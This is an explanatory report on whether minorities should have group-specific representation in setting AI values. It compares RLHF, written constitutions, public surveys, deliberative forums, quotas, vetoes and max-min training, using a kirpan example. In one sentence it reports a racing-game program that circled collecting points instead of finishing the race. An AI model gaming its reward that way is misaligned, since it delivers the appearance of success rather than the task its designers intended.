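# Should minorities have their own say in setting the values of AI systems?

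## How people's values are gathered for AI systems

Alignment means making an AI system behave in accordance with chosen goals, values or rules. This report mostly concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) divides their training into two stages. The model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of it, after which it can continue any document but also reproduces the biases in that text. The developer, meaning the company or other body that trains the model, then trains it further to hold a conversation, turn down some requests and take a certain tone on touchy subjects. For this second stage, someone has to set a standard for what counts as a good answer.

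*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) splits the problem of aligning AI with human values into a technical question and a normative one. The technical question is how to build values into a system so that it reliably acts on them. This can go wrong. For example, one program trained to maximise its score in a racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The normative question is which values to build in, and who has the right to decide.

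Gabriel doubts that engineers can first work out how to build values into AI systems and then load in whatever values people settle on later. Much of AI training works by maximising a numerical reward, which suits moral theories that also maximise something, such as total happiness. It suits rights less well, because a right protects a person even when overriding it would raise the total. If Gabriel is correct, the choice of training method already favours some values over others, and it may disadvantage people who depend on rights because they are outnumbered.

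Having an AI system learn from what people do does not settle what values it should have. Somebody still has to decide whose behaviour goes into the data, and people's existing choices may be mistaken.

### Fair principles where people disagree

Gabriel looks for principles that people with different moralities could accept as fair, instead of trying to find the true moral theory and encode it. Each of the main moral theories in Western philosophy has strongly counterintuitive implications in some cases or leaves too much open. Even being certain which theory is true would not help much. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, Gabriel argues that people hold different and reasonable beliefs about value, and that evidence and argument will not lead them all to agree. A developer that built one moral doctrine into a powerful technology would therefore be imposing it on everyone who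 rejects it.

To find such principles for AI, Gabriel draws on several methods that political theorists proposed for the state. One is to look for an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people endorse for different reasons. Human rights are Gabriel's leading candidate, though support is much wider for rights against violence than for rights to goods and services. Another is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel suggests that they would want AI to be safe, and might insist that it bring the greatest benefit to the worst off. The third is to add up people's views fairly, using social choice theory, the study of how to combine many individual judgments into a collective one.

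These proposals differ in how they treat small groups. A person behind the veil of ignorance has a reason to protect a tiny faith, because they might turn out to belong to it, even if none of its members ever fills in a survey. Adding up people's views gives a group weight only for the members who were counted.

In practice, developers mostly do something closer to adding up people's answers. They ask people, through ratings, surveys, votes or discussion, which values or rules a system should follow, a process called value elicitation. They then need an aggregation rule, such as a majority vote or an average, to turn the many answers into one target for the system. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) separates the work into eliciting values, reconciling them and training the model on the result, and somebody makes choices at each of these steps.

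### Ratings that train a reward model

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (July 2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero still called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) arguably the most common approach to alignment. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Hired raters first wrote good answers, which the model learned to imitate. Raters then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs (nine answers make 36) and used them to train a reward model, a second program that gives any answer a single score. Finally, they trained the main model to produce answers that score well.

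The difference between two answers' scores represents the log odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If nine raters in ten prefer answer A to answer B, the odds are nine to one, and the best-fitting difference is the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2 points in favour of A. That difference is the same whether every rater chooses A nine times in ten or one rater in ten belongs to a group that always prefers B. The scores don't record who disagreed, and the last step of training pushes the model towards A for everyone who sends that prompt.

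OpenAI chose the participants, about 40 contractors, through two hiring services and a screening test. The test favoured people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, whether or not they belonged to those groups. The questions came mostly from people already using OpenAI's models, though the contractors wrote some, and over 96% of the material was in English. OpenAI also wrote the instructions for rating. Any two raters agreed about 73% of the time, but the reward model combined their ratings into a single score that didn't show where they disagreed.

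Those figures describe one early system, and companies disclose little about their current methods. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale say the basic limits remain. A choice between two answers does not show why a person made it or how much it mattered to them, and a single reward model averages preferences that may conflict.

### A written constitution

A developer can also write a model constitution, a list of principles used to train or guide an AI model. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researchers gave a model prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. They had the model criticise each answer using a principle picked at random from the list and then rewrite the answer, and they trained the model on the rewrites. In a later stage, a model compared pairs of answers using the principles, and its judgments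 replaced human ratings of harm, while people still rated helpfulness.

About ten principles replaced tens of thousands of human ratings, which makes the standard far easier to inspect but also concentrates the power to set it. Bai and colleagues wrote that they had chosen the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research, and that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them. The researchers settled the wording, and the model applied it. The public took no part, so the method had no voting rule for combining people's views.

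The documents have grown since, but staff still decide what they say. In January 2026, Anthropic published a long new constitution that gives reasons instead of a bare list of principles. In *Claude's new constitution*, the company explains that Claude itself uses the text to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers, and that outside experts gave feedback on it. Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change to its counterpart, the Model Spec, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which also credits public feedback with many revisions. Outsiders can comment on either document, but neither company describes giving them a vote on the final wording.

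### Surveys and votes

Some developers have asked the wider public what values AI systems should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a multi-stage method for bringing public input into a model's training. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had picked in advance, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants had to be able to read English but could write their explanations in their native language.

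OpenAI then compared these rankings with those of a model that applied the existing Model Spec, and found that they agreed about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, a researcher or another model drafted changes to the rules. Internal reviewers adopted some of the changes, deferred others and set the rest aside. The work focused on preferences that participants shared. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not take the final proposals back to the participants, and that on some issues no single default will satisfy everyone.

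A method for combining people's values does not have to favour the most widely held ones. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes a study in which a language model interviewed 500 Americans about what matters in divisive situations, such as giving advice about abortion, and participants judged which of the resulting values were wisest. Values from women who had sought such advice often ranked highest, although nobody had marked those women out as experts. About 89% of participants thought the outcome was fair even if their own value did not win. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to treat people only as individuals, but the method depends on other participants recognising the worth of an experience they have not had, which may be harder when a practice is unfamiliar to nearly all of them.

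### Discussion in small groups

Deliberation lets participants hear each other's reasons before they settle on a view. A person can explain a practice that nobody else in the room knows, which they couldn't do by ranking four answers. The organiser chooses who comes and what they discuss. Unless the group votes, whoever writes up the meeting decides what the group concluded, and therefore how participants' views are combined.

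Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes the company's dialogues with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. People who attended meetings in late March told Scientific American that the goal was to help refine Claude's constitution. The company says more loosely that it hopes the conversations "might inform" the constitution and the values it trains into Claude. Anthropic chose the participants, who were mostly learned or prominent members of their traditions, and it alone decides how to use their views. The result it reports in most detail is technical. After a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, staff gave Claude a tool that returns a reminder of its ethical commitments, and misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests.

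### Where a small group can drop out

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether to worry that a child in the same class carries a small dagger for religious reasons. The child is Sikh, and the dagger is a kirpan, which initiated Sikhs wear as an article of faith. The chatbot could treat the kirpan as a weapon on school grounds and advise the parent to report it, or it could explain what the kirpan is and why Sikhs wear it, and suggest asking the school about its rules. Neither answer is neutral. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) describes such replies as "value-laden depictions of social groups". The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic is turning to religion to shape Claude’s values* cites an analysis of millions of chatbot conversations in which questions about religion made up roughly 5%.

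If Sikhs are 1% of the population from which a developer recruits, and it picks 40 raters at random, the chance that none of them is Sikh is about 67% (0.99^40). For a discussion group of twelve, the chance is about 89%. A survey of 1,000 people should include about ten Sikhs, or fewer if a language requirement excludes some.

Those ten may never be asked about the kirpan, because the company picks the prompts and a person who sees at most 20 of them will probably not see one on that subject. Open questions help a little. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed replies from 1,500 people in 75 countries who described in their own words how an AI system should behave. The replies averaged 40 words, though, and the most common theme, truthfulness, came up in 49% of them. Few people describing in 40 words how AI should behave in general will mention what a chatbot tells other people's parents about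 one religious object.

If the question does come up, people who wish the ten Sikhs no harm can still outvote them. Participants who have never heard of a kirpan may prefer the answer that sounds safer for children. If 700 of the 1,000 choose that answer, it wins even if all ten Sikhs vote the other way. A developer looking for preferences shared across the crowd would have no reason to notice the ten.

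A minority's view can also be lost in drafting. Ten Sikhs might write that the chatbot should explain the kirpan as an article of faith before it mentions weapons. A drafter condensing thousands of comments could turn this into a rule about showing respect for religious objects, and a polite answer telling the parent to report the child would satisfy that rule. A general constitution leaves similar room for interpretation. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks for particular delicacy on religion, where reasonable people disagree, and lets the model explain a practice such as tarot reading on its own terms. It also asks for care where a practice may involve harm. The parent wants to know whether the kirpan is a matter of faith or of harm, and the constitution leaves that to the model's judgement. Checking the drafted rule with the ten Sikhs would catch some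 bad paraphrases, though they might disagree about which answer is accurate.

A developer could fix much of this while still treating everyone purely as an individual, by recruiting more widely and in more languages, letting participants add their own questions, and showing them the final wording. But a perfectly fair sample of 1,000 would still include only ten Sikhs, and the other 990 people would each have an equal say in an answer that will mostly affect Sikh children. *Justice After Identity* (2026) raises the general worry that alignment can reflect majority values while placing serious burdens on minorities. This leaves open whether it is enough to count everyone equally as an individual, or whether some groups need input as groups.

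## What group-specific representation is and the forms it can take

Group-specific representation is any arrangement that gives a group, as a group, input into the values or rules an AI system follows, beyond the input its members have as individuals in the general process. Examples include asking a Sikh organisation to propose a rule about the kirpan and holding two places on a panel for Sikhs. Inviting Sikhs to fill in a survey on the same terms as everyone else does not count. The definition does not specify who speaks for the group or whether the developer has to do what they ask.

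Not every set of people with a shared preference is a group in the relevant sense. Hobbs (2017), writing about states in *Democratic Theory and Constitutional Design*, separates interest groups from marginalised groups based on hereditary identities such as ethnicity or culture. People join and leave interest groups, and those who lose one vote can find new allies for the next. Members of marginalised groups are born into them and may lose repeatedly on the questions that matter most to them.

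### Similar arrangements that are something else

A ban on discrimination limits how a system may treat people, whoever wrote its rules. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses the moderation of online comments to illustrate how this differs from giving people a say. A developer may decide that fairness means removing comments by Black and White users equally often, and it can enforce this without asking either group. That leaves open who should help decide whether a comment deserves removal.

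A group can also get special treatment without having any say. In *Classifying Cultural Rights*, Levy sorts the claims that cultural minorities make on states, and separates exemptions, such as letting Sikhs ride motorcycles without a helmet, from representation, such as the Māori voting roll for New Zealand's parliament. By the same logic, a developer that wrote a rule protecting the kirpan without consulting any Sikhs would have given them an exemption but not representation.

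Levy has another category, assistance, for measures that help a minority do what the majority can do unaided, such as multilingual ballots and affirmative action. In AI, the nearest counterparts are better data in a minority language, which helps its speakers use a chatbot as easily as other people do, and diverse hiring, which opens jobs at the developer to more people. Sources often conflate hiring with representation. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) reports that 26 organisations encourage giving affected communities a voice in the design of AI, and supports this aim with figures on how few women and Black people work in AI research. But hiring a Sikh engineer does not give Sikhs a representative, because the engineer works for the developer and other Sikhs did not choose that engineer to speak for them.

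*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) argues that including minorities means more than filling gaps in the data. More Punjabi text might help a model describe the kirpan accurately, but Sikhs may still disagree about which description is accurate. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* points out that someone then needs the authority to decide.

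Models that adapt to each user give people control over the answers they get themselves. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, agree that users should ideally make most decisions about how they use AI, except those that significantly affect other people. How to answer the kirpan question is one such decision. The other child's parent is the user, so the chatbot adapts to that parent. The Sikh family could set up its own chatbot however it liked, but that wouldn't change the answer the parent gets.

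### Standing for people and acting for them

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), distinguished several meanings of "representation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes two that people easily mix up. In descriptive representation, a representative stands for people by resembling them in appearance, interests or experience, and is judged by how accurate the resemblance is. In substantive representation, a representative acts for people and is judged by whether the results serve their interests. A lawyer who is not a Sikh can act for Sikhs, while a Sikh panellist who never brings up the kirpan resembles other Sikhs but does not act for them on that subject. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* notes that German has separate verbs, *vertreten* for acting for someone and *darstellen* for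 portraying something.

A random sample provides descriptive representation, which is useful because the sample resembles the population. A developer that reads the answers of 1,000 randomly chosen people learns roughly what everyone would have said. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, Farrell applies Pitkin's analysis to the randomly chosen panels that are popular in debates about AI and democracy. On Pitkin's account, descriptive representation consists of giving information about people. The public has not authorised the panellists to make commitments on its behalf, and they don't have to answer to the public afterwards. Farrell adds that the panel has probably dissolved before most people can find out what it decided.

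Resemblance also depends on which features the organisers choose to match. The Ash Center's *Mini-Public Selection* (2023) explains that organisers usually combine random selection with a requirement that the panel reflect the population's demographic and ideological makeup. A panel could match a country closely on age, sex and political views and still contain no Sikhs. If a survey includes ten Sikhs, they represent other Sikhs only in the sense that their answers are evidence of what other Sikhs think. They have no duty to other Sikhs to answer the question about the kirpan. Delegates whom a group chooses and can replace are accountable to it in a way that members of a sample are not.

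### Quotas and extra places

A proportional quota reserves places according to a group's share of the population. If Sikhs are 1% of the population, a quota guarantees them ten places in a survey of 1,000. A random draw would also select ten on average, but it could easily select six or fourteen. The quota removes that variation without raising the group's expected share. It may not help in a small exercise, because 1% of 40 raters is 0.4, which rounds to zero places. The developer still chooses the questions, the aggregation rule and the final wording.

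A quota that only mirrors the census falls just outside the definition of group-specific representation, even though it names the group. Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, argues that giving selected groups more places in legislatures, to bring them closer to their share of the population, makes sense only when something in the existing process keeps their numbers down. If an English-language requirement cuts the number of Sikhs from ten to six, for example, the quota restores four people whom a fair count of individuals would have included anyway. Each of the ten still answers as an individual and counts once. The quota would become group-specific if it gave Sikhs more places than their share, or gave the people in those places some role as Sikhs.

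Oversampling does the first of these. A developer might recruit 100 Sikhs among its 1,000 participants and then give each of their answers a tenth of the usual weight. Sikhs would still have 1% of the total weight, but the developer would know much more about what they think. If opinion among them is evenly split, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points with ten respondents and about 10 with 100.

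The developer could instead count the 100 answers in full, which would give Sikhs a tenth of the vote. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view", according to Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026). Whoever sets the weights in such an average decides how much each group's views count.

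Giving a minority even a tenth of the vote may change little. Suppose Sikhs had held 100 of the 1,000 places in the kirpan vote that they lost by 700 to 300. If they all voted together and everyone else split as before, they would still lose by about 636 to 364. They would need nearly 300 places to reverse the result.

Extra votes also have a drawback in principle, because they make the result depend on who cast which vote. Hobbs cites a theorem that, for choices between two options, majority rule is the only procedure that always gives a result, ignores who cast which vote, favours neither option in advance and lets a single changed vote break a tie.

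### Seats on a panel

Reserved seats help a minority more when a panel deliberates than when it votes. If a developer reserves two of a panel's twelve seats for Sikhs, those two members can explain the kirpan to the others before anyone votes. Mansbridge argues that a deliberating legislature should ideally include at least one person to speak for each group that has something new to contribute. On that view, a seat can be valuable even if its holder never wins a vote. The developer still decides which groups get seats and how many, and usually chooses who fills them.

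Gordon and colleagues built a system that uses simulated jurors to represent different groups. It learns to predict how each person who labelled a set of online comments would judge a new one. The person running the system chooses how many jurors are, for example, women or Black, and the jury's predicted verdict decides whether the comment counts as toxic. When 18 moderators of online communities tried it, their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the original dataset implied, and the verdict changed for 14% of comments.

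So the allocation of seats can change outcomes. But the simulated jurors could not persuade each other or raise a point nobody had thought of, and the moderators could rearrange the seats whenever they liked.

### A forum for one group

In a separate forum, members of a group talk among themselves, before or instead of meeting everyone else. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) describe eight online focus groups that Google DeepMind held with 44 people in the United States, with separate sessions for women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants. Women are a minority only in the sense of holding less power, since they are not outnumbered.

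Experts on hateful speech suggested themes for each group, and the researchers selected sample conversations with a chatbot for the participants to discuss. Two researchers then turned the participants' comments into rules and merged similar rules from different groups, which left 38. Outside experts checked the rules against what the participants had said.

*CALMA* (2025), which presents another method for finding out which values matter to a community, describes STELA as using samples chosen by researchers and themes fixed in advance. This is mostly right, but in each group's first session the moderator asked what the themes had missed, and the researchers used the answers to prepare the second session. The participants therefore had some influence over the agenda, while Google DeepMind chose the groups and drafted the rules. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), researchers recruited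 participants through community networks and held three sessions for each of five African communities. These participants evaluated AI-generated stories, so they too were mainly responding to material that other people had prepared.

The way a developer asks groups about their values can favour some groups over others. The anthropologist Webb Keane told Fortune that thinking of religion as a rule book suits scriptural religions, mostly the Abrahamic ones, and risks distorting faiths whose followers do not see them mainly as systems of ethics. If a developer gives every religious group its own forum but asks each for a list of principles, some will find it much easier to answer than others.

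### A right to an answer, a veto and a separate model

A duty to answer would require the developer to consider each of the group's proposals and either adopt it or explain publicly why not. A Sikh forum could then have its own rule about the kirpan considered and learn the outcome. OpenAI owed no group such an explanation when it decided which proposals from its public survey to adopt. Under a stronger duty, the group's rule would take effect unless the developer rejected it on grounds set in advance, though the developer would still make the final decision.

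A veto would let the group block a rule that concerns it. Sikhs could stop a rule telling the chatbot to treat every kirpan as a weapon, however many other participants supported it. The political theorist Iris Marion Young wanted oppressed groups in democracies to have all three of these powers: to organise themselves, to have their proposals considered and to veto policies that directly affect them. Someone would have to decide which rules concern which group, and non-Sikh parents could reasonably say that a rule about knives at school concerns them too. If the developer decides, it can narrow the veto until almost no rules are covered.

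A veto also works differently for a chatbot than for a legislature. When a minority blocks a bill, the old law stays in force. If Sikhs block a rule about the kirpan, the model will still answer the parent's question, based on whatever it picked up in the rest of its training. Unless Sikhs can also propose a rule, their veto may leave them with an answer that nobody chose.

A group has the most control when it sets the values of its own model, perhaps one it builds itself. Hobbs describes a similar option for states, in which the group decides certain issues instead of the majority. This is close to self-government, which the philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguishes from special representation as a kind of group right. If the group adapts an existing model, the original developer still controls the model it started from and may limit how the group can use it.

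The group's control also extends only to people who use its model, and the worried parent is probably using a different one. A veto over a single rule in a popular chatbot could do more for Sikh children than complete control of a chatbot that only Sikhs use. A group's model can also be used in wider decisions. In WeBuildAI, a system that Gordon and colleagues mention, stakeholders build models of their own beliefs, and an algorithm gives each model one vote. But then the other models can outvote the group's model.

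### Consultation and decision power

How much a group gains from any of these arrangements also depends on how much power the process has over the developer. Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale that starts at level 0, where the developer decides alone. At level 1, a public process informs the developer, which interprets the results as it wishes. At level 2, the process produces a finished rule that takes effect unless the developer amends or vetoes it by a procedure set in advance. At level 3, the result is binding. At the second-highest level, the developer also gives up control over when such processes start, and at the highest, over how they work.

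They put Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* at level 1. A roughly representative group of Americans proposed and evaluated principles, and Anthropic trained a research model on the results and later used one of the clauses to train a model it released. Meta's Community Forums on AI are also at level 1. The rulings of Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts are at level 4 because they bind the company, but the board's broader policy advice is not binding. The board shows that a body can have considerable power without being representative, since Meta did not design it to represent the public.

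The scale measures the power of the public as a whole, and no level on it lets one part of the public block the rest. A group's influence therefore depends both on its say within the exercise and on the exercise's power over the developer. Two seats on a panel whose decisions are binding may give Sikhs more influence than a forum of their own that the developer can ignore. The ranking of forms from quota to veto holds only when the developer is equally bound in each case.

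A non-binding consultation can still count as group-specific representation, because the definition requires input, not control. But the group's views have to reach the people who write the rules before the rules are final. If a developer holds a forum for publicity after that, the group has had no input.

Anthropic's dialogues with religious and cross-cultural groups, which may influence Claude's constitution, are harder to classify. Anthropic says it does not want to align Claude with any one tradition's worldview and is looking for careful thinking about how good character forms. This is closer to asking experts for advice than to letting a community press its own claims. A theologian could help Anthropic a great deal without telling it what ordinary believers want from a chatbot.

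Farrell thinks many people working on public input to AI are sincere, but points out that non-binding panels also suit companies, which can ignore any conclusions they find inconvenient. But Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving more power to a process with uninformed or unrepresentative participants could bind a developer to a bad decision. STELA included only 9 to 12 people from each group, which would be a weak basis for a binding rule on behalf of all African Americans. It would be enough to justify requiring a developer to respond to the group's proposals, since the developer would only have to explain what is wrong with a bad one.

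## Whether ordinary elicitation loses minority values

The case for giving minorities their own input depends on the factual premise that a process which treats everyone purely as an individual loses some of what minorities value. This could happen in two ways. A developer may hear from too few members of a group to know what they think, in which case it can recruit more people. Or it may learn what they think but combine everyone's answers in a way that gives theirs no effect, and recruiting more people in the same proportions would not change that.

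### Small numbers in a fair sample

A random sample of 1,000 people will include about 20 members of a group that makes up 2% of the population, though chance could make it as few as 11 or as many as 29. If those 20 split evenly on a question, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 22 percentage points, so anywhere from 28% to 72% of the whole group might hold either view. For the full sample, the margin is about 3 points.

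If 14 of the 20 members favour an answer, the developer still can't rule out that the group as a whole is evenly split. With a sample of 200, the margin of error for an even split falls to about 7 points, so if 140 members favour an answer, the developer can be confident that most of the group does.

The developer would need 10,000 participants for a fair sample to include 200 members of the group. Oversampling the group would cost far less, but the developer has to know in advance which group to look for.

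A study can also have many participants but few raters for each question. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's responses. Each person rated five of 1,761 prompt-response pairs, so each response had about three raters. If 2% of raters belonged to some group, about 94% of the responses would have had no rater from it. A model can generalise from one response to similar ones, but that won't help with a subject that nobody from the group rated.

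### Outvoted with everyone counted

Even if we knew exactly what everyone wants, we would still have to decide how to use that information. For example, a question might have two possible answers. Answer A is worth 10 points to each member of a 90% majority and nothing to a 10% minority. Answer B is worth 9 points to each member of the majority and 8 to each member of the minority.

| | Majority (90%) | Minority (10%) | Average | Worst-off group |
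|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 10 | 0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| Answer B | 9 | 8 | 8.9 | 8 |

A wins a majority vote by 90 to 10. It also wins on the average, narrowly. B wins if only the worst-off group counts, because the worst-off group gets 8 under B and 0 under A. No one has been left out here, and asking a million people instead of a thousand would give the same three results.

Increasing the minority's weight changes which option has the higher average well before it changes the result of the vote. If the minority has a share *w* of the total weight, A averages 10(1 − *w*) and B averages 9(1 − *w*) + 8*w*. B's average is higher when 8*w* is greater than 1 − *w*, or when *w* is above one ninth (about 11.1%). At that threshold, each minority member counts 1.125 times as much as a majority member. A would still win the vote until the minority had more than half the weight.

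The average was close in this example because the minority was fairly large. A 2% minority with the same preferences would need the same one ninth of the weight, so each of its members would have to count more than six times as much as anyone outside it. It would be much harder to ask other participants to accept that.

The worst-off rule avoids arguments about weights, but it ignores what everyone else loses. If B were worth only 1 point to everybody, the rule would still pick it over A, and 90% of people would lose nine points so that 10% could gain one. A group can also get its way by exaggerating how bad an answer would be for it, which is a problem for averages too. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a group. If the groups are small enough, one person with unusual tastes could determine the answer for everyone.

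### What a reward model learns from pooled comparisons

The points in the example are rarely available in practice, because a reward model learns which answers raters chose but not how much the choice mattered to them. If everyone chooses the answer they prefer, the reward model scores A higher.

Real raters are less consistent, so their choices reveal a little of this information. The statistical model behind most reward models assumes that people choose their preferred answer more reliably when the difference matters more to them. If one point in the example equals one unit on that model's scale, majority members would choose A about 73% of the time and minority members almost never would. A would then win 66% of all comparisons instead of 90%, and the minority would have to supply about 32% of the comparisons to reverse the result. Pooled comparisons therefore reflect how much people care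 more than a vote would but less than an average would, because once members of a group choose B nearly every time, caring even more makes almost no difference.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons fits an average of the different groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. They also calculated a minimum distance between that model and one that would fit a particular group. This minimum rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks. It applies even with unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons in the same proportions can't remove it.

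They also ran an experiment in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, played raters from two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model correctly predicted one group's choices 70% of the time. When the other group outnumbered it two to one, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 49%, and at ten to one it was 42%. Both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy for the majority stayed at around 72%.

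Most of the loss had happened by a ratio of two to one, when the minority still supplied a third of the data, so a group did not have to be tiny to be affected. But the raters were simulated and instructed to want different things, and what real groups want overlaps much more. The experiment is good evidence for how the loss happens, but we can't infer much from it about how large the loss is among real people.

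### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose max-min training as a remedy. It applies the worst-off rule by training a language model to maximise the lowest score that any group gives it.

The method begins with several reward models instead of one. A program assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each reward model on its own raters, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Raters don't have to say which group they belong to. In the experiment, every simulated rater was in the right group after four rounds. The program then trains the language model in small steps. At each step, it finds the group whose reward model scores the current answers lowest and adjusts the language model to raise that score.

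In one test, GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the original model's, judging by each group's preferences in turn. By the minority's preferences, the max-min model won 60% of the time, while a model trained on a single reward model with a ten-to-one majority won 45%. By the majority's preferences, the figures were 57.5% and 55%, so the majority did not lose out. However, the max-min model's raters were evenly divided between the two groups. A single reward model trained on evenly divided raters reached 52% for the minority, so much of the improvement came from having equal numbers. The remaining eight points are weak evidence for the max-min method because the test used only 50 prompts.

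The preferences in these experiments could also be easier to reconcile than those that divide people in real life. In a smaller trial, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, so a short, positive review would satisfy both groups. There is no similar compromise between people who want a chatbot to advise a parent to report a kirpan and people who want it to advise against reporting. When no answer suits everyone, max-min training favors whichever group would otherwise do worst, so the objections to the worst-off rule still apply.

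Max-min training also depends on good sampling. It can keep a majority from outweighing a minority, but only if the data contain enough of that minority for the program to find it. The researchers set the program to find two groups, and each had plenty of members. Twenty people who differ from everyone else on one subject, but who mostly rated other subjects, would probably be placed in a larger group.

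### A rule that needs both groups to agree

*Collective Constitutional AI* describes a public exercise whose rule for choosing principles was meant to prevent a "tyranny of the majority". Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited 1,002 American adults. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because the survey company could not track it. The sample also excluded people who had never heard of generative AI.

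The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and submit their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, and participants had to vote on 30 before adding any. Participants submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training could not meet, which left 275. Participants cast 38,252 votes, or at most about 139 per remaining statement on average. A group that made up 2% of the sample would have cast about three of the votes on each statement.

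The software then grouped participants by how they had voted, without using any information about who they were, and found two opinion groups. Before the researchers removed invalid entries, Group A had 708 members and Group B had 386. Each statement's "group-aware consensus" score was the estimated share of Group A that agreed with it multiplied by the estimated share of Group B that did.

Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates makes it hard for a statement to score high with only one group's support. If 95% of Group A and 40% of Group B agree, about 76% of all participants are in favour, but the score is 0.95 × 0.40, or 0.38. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement that everyone in Group A supported still needed support from at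 least 72.3% of Group B. They chose that level to keep the two constitutions comparable, and it doesn't reflect any view about how much protection a smaller group should have.

Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's, keeping everything else the same. The two sets of principles shared about half their ideas. The public's set put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible, and it included a principle about adapting to people with disabilities. In a test of whether models rely on stereotypes when a question leaves out the relevant facts, the public model was less biased in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. The two models did equally well in tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

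The disability principle is evidence that general processes don't always neglect minorities. It needed wide support in both groups to pass, so many people who are not disabled must have voted for it. But most people already know that disabled people exist and what some of them need. A principle about the kirpan would have needed the same level of support from people who had mostly never heard of one.

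A lower score for stereotyping also doesn't show that minorities' own values reached the constitution. The researchers decided not to analyse votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly because they did not want to claim that their participants spoke for anyone else. That was a reasonable choice, but it means the exercise can't show whether any racial or religious minority's values were left out.

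### Whether Group B lost

Caputo (2026) objects in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that the exercise was a form of majority rule and left Group B's values out of the constitution. He points out that the two groups strongly disagreed about whether AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and whether it should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights.

Anthropic describes keeping the statements that passed a threshold of consensus within both groups. This process could reject a statement with 76% support, so "majority rule" describes it poorly. The rule is also symmetrical. A statement that 95% of Group B and 40% of Group A supported would have failed with the same score of 0.38, so Group B could block a statement as easily as Group A, which was nearly twice its size. The constitution therefore left out what was distinctive about either group.

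Caputo is right, though, that Group B could not get its own values adopted. Like a veto, such a rule can keep a principle out but can't put one in against opposition. When a principle is left out, the model falls back on the rest of its training, which in Caputo's view tends to reproduce the most common opinion in the text it learned from. Leaving out a statement about marginalised communities therefore gives its opponents roughly what they wanted, rather than a compromise. As a remedy, Caputo proposes a set of higher-ranking principles that include protection for minority rights, which need not involve giving any group a separate say.

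The rule protects small groups much less than it protects Group B, which had about a third of the participants. People who make up 2% of the sample and differ from everyone else on one subject will be placed in one of the larger groups. If they were all in Group B, they would be about 6% of it. If they all rejected a statement that every other participant accepted, its score would be 1 × 0.94, far above the cut-off, and it would go into the constitution.

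Treating the 2% as a third group would reverse that result, because their unanimous opposition would bring the score to zero. But only about three of them vote on a typical statement, so one disagreement would cut the group's support to two thirds. That is below the cut-off even if everyone else agreed, so a single person could block a principle by accident. A rule that gives small groups this much power needs far more of their members than an ordinary sample provides.

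### Keeping disagreement in the data

Developers often combine several people's ratings of a response into one before training a model on them, which can erase minority opinions. If two raters give a response 2 out of 5 for toxicity and a third gives it 5, a majority vote produces a 2. An average produces a 3, which at least reflects the third rater's objection.

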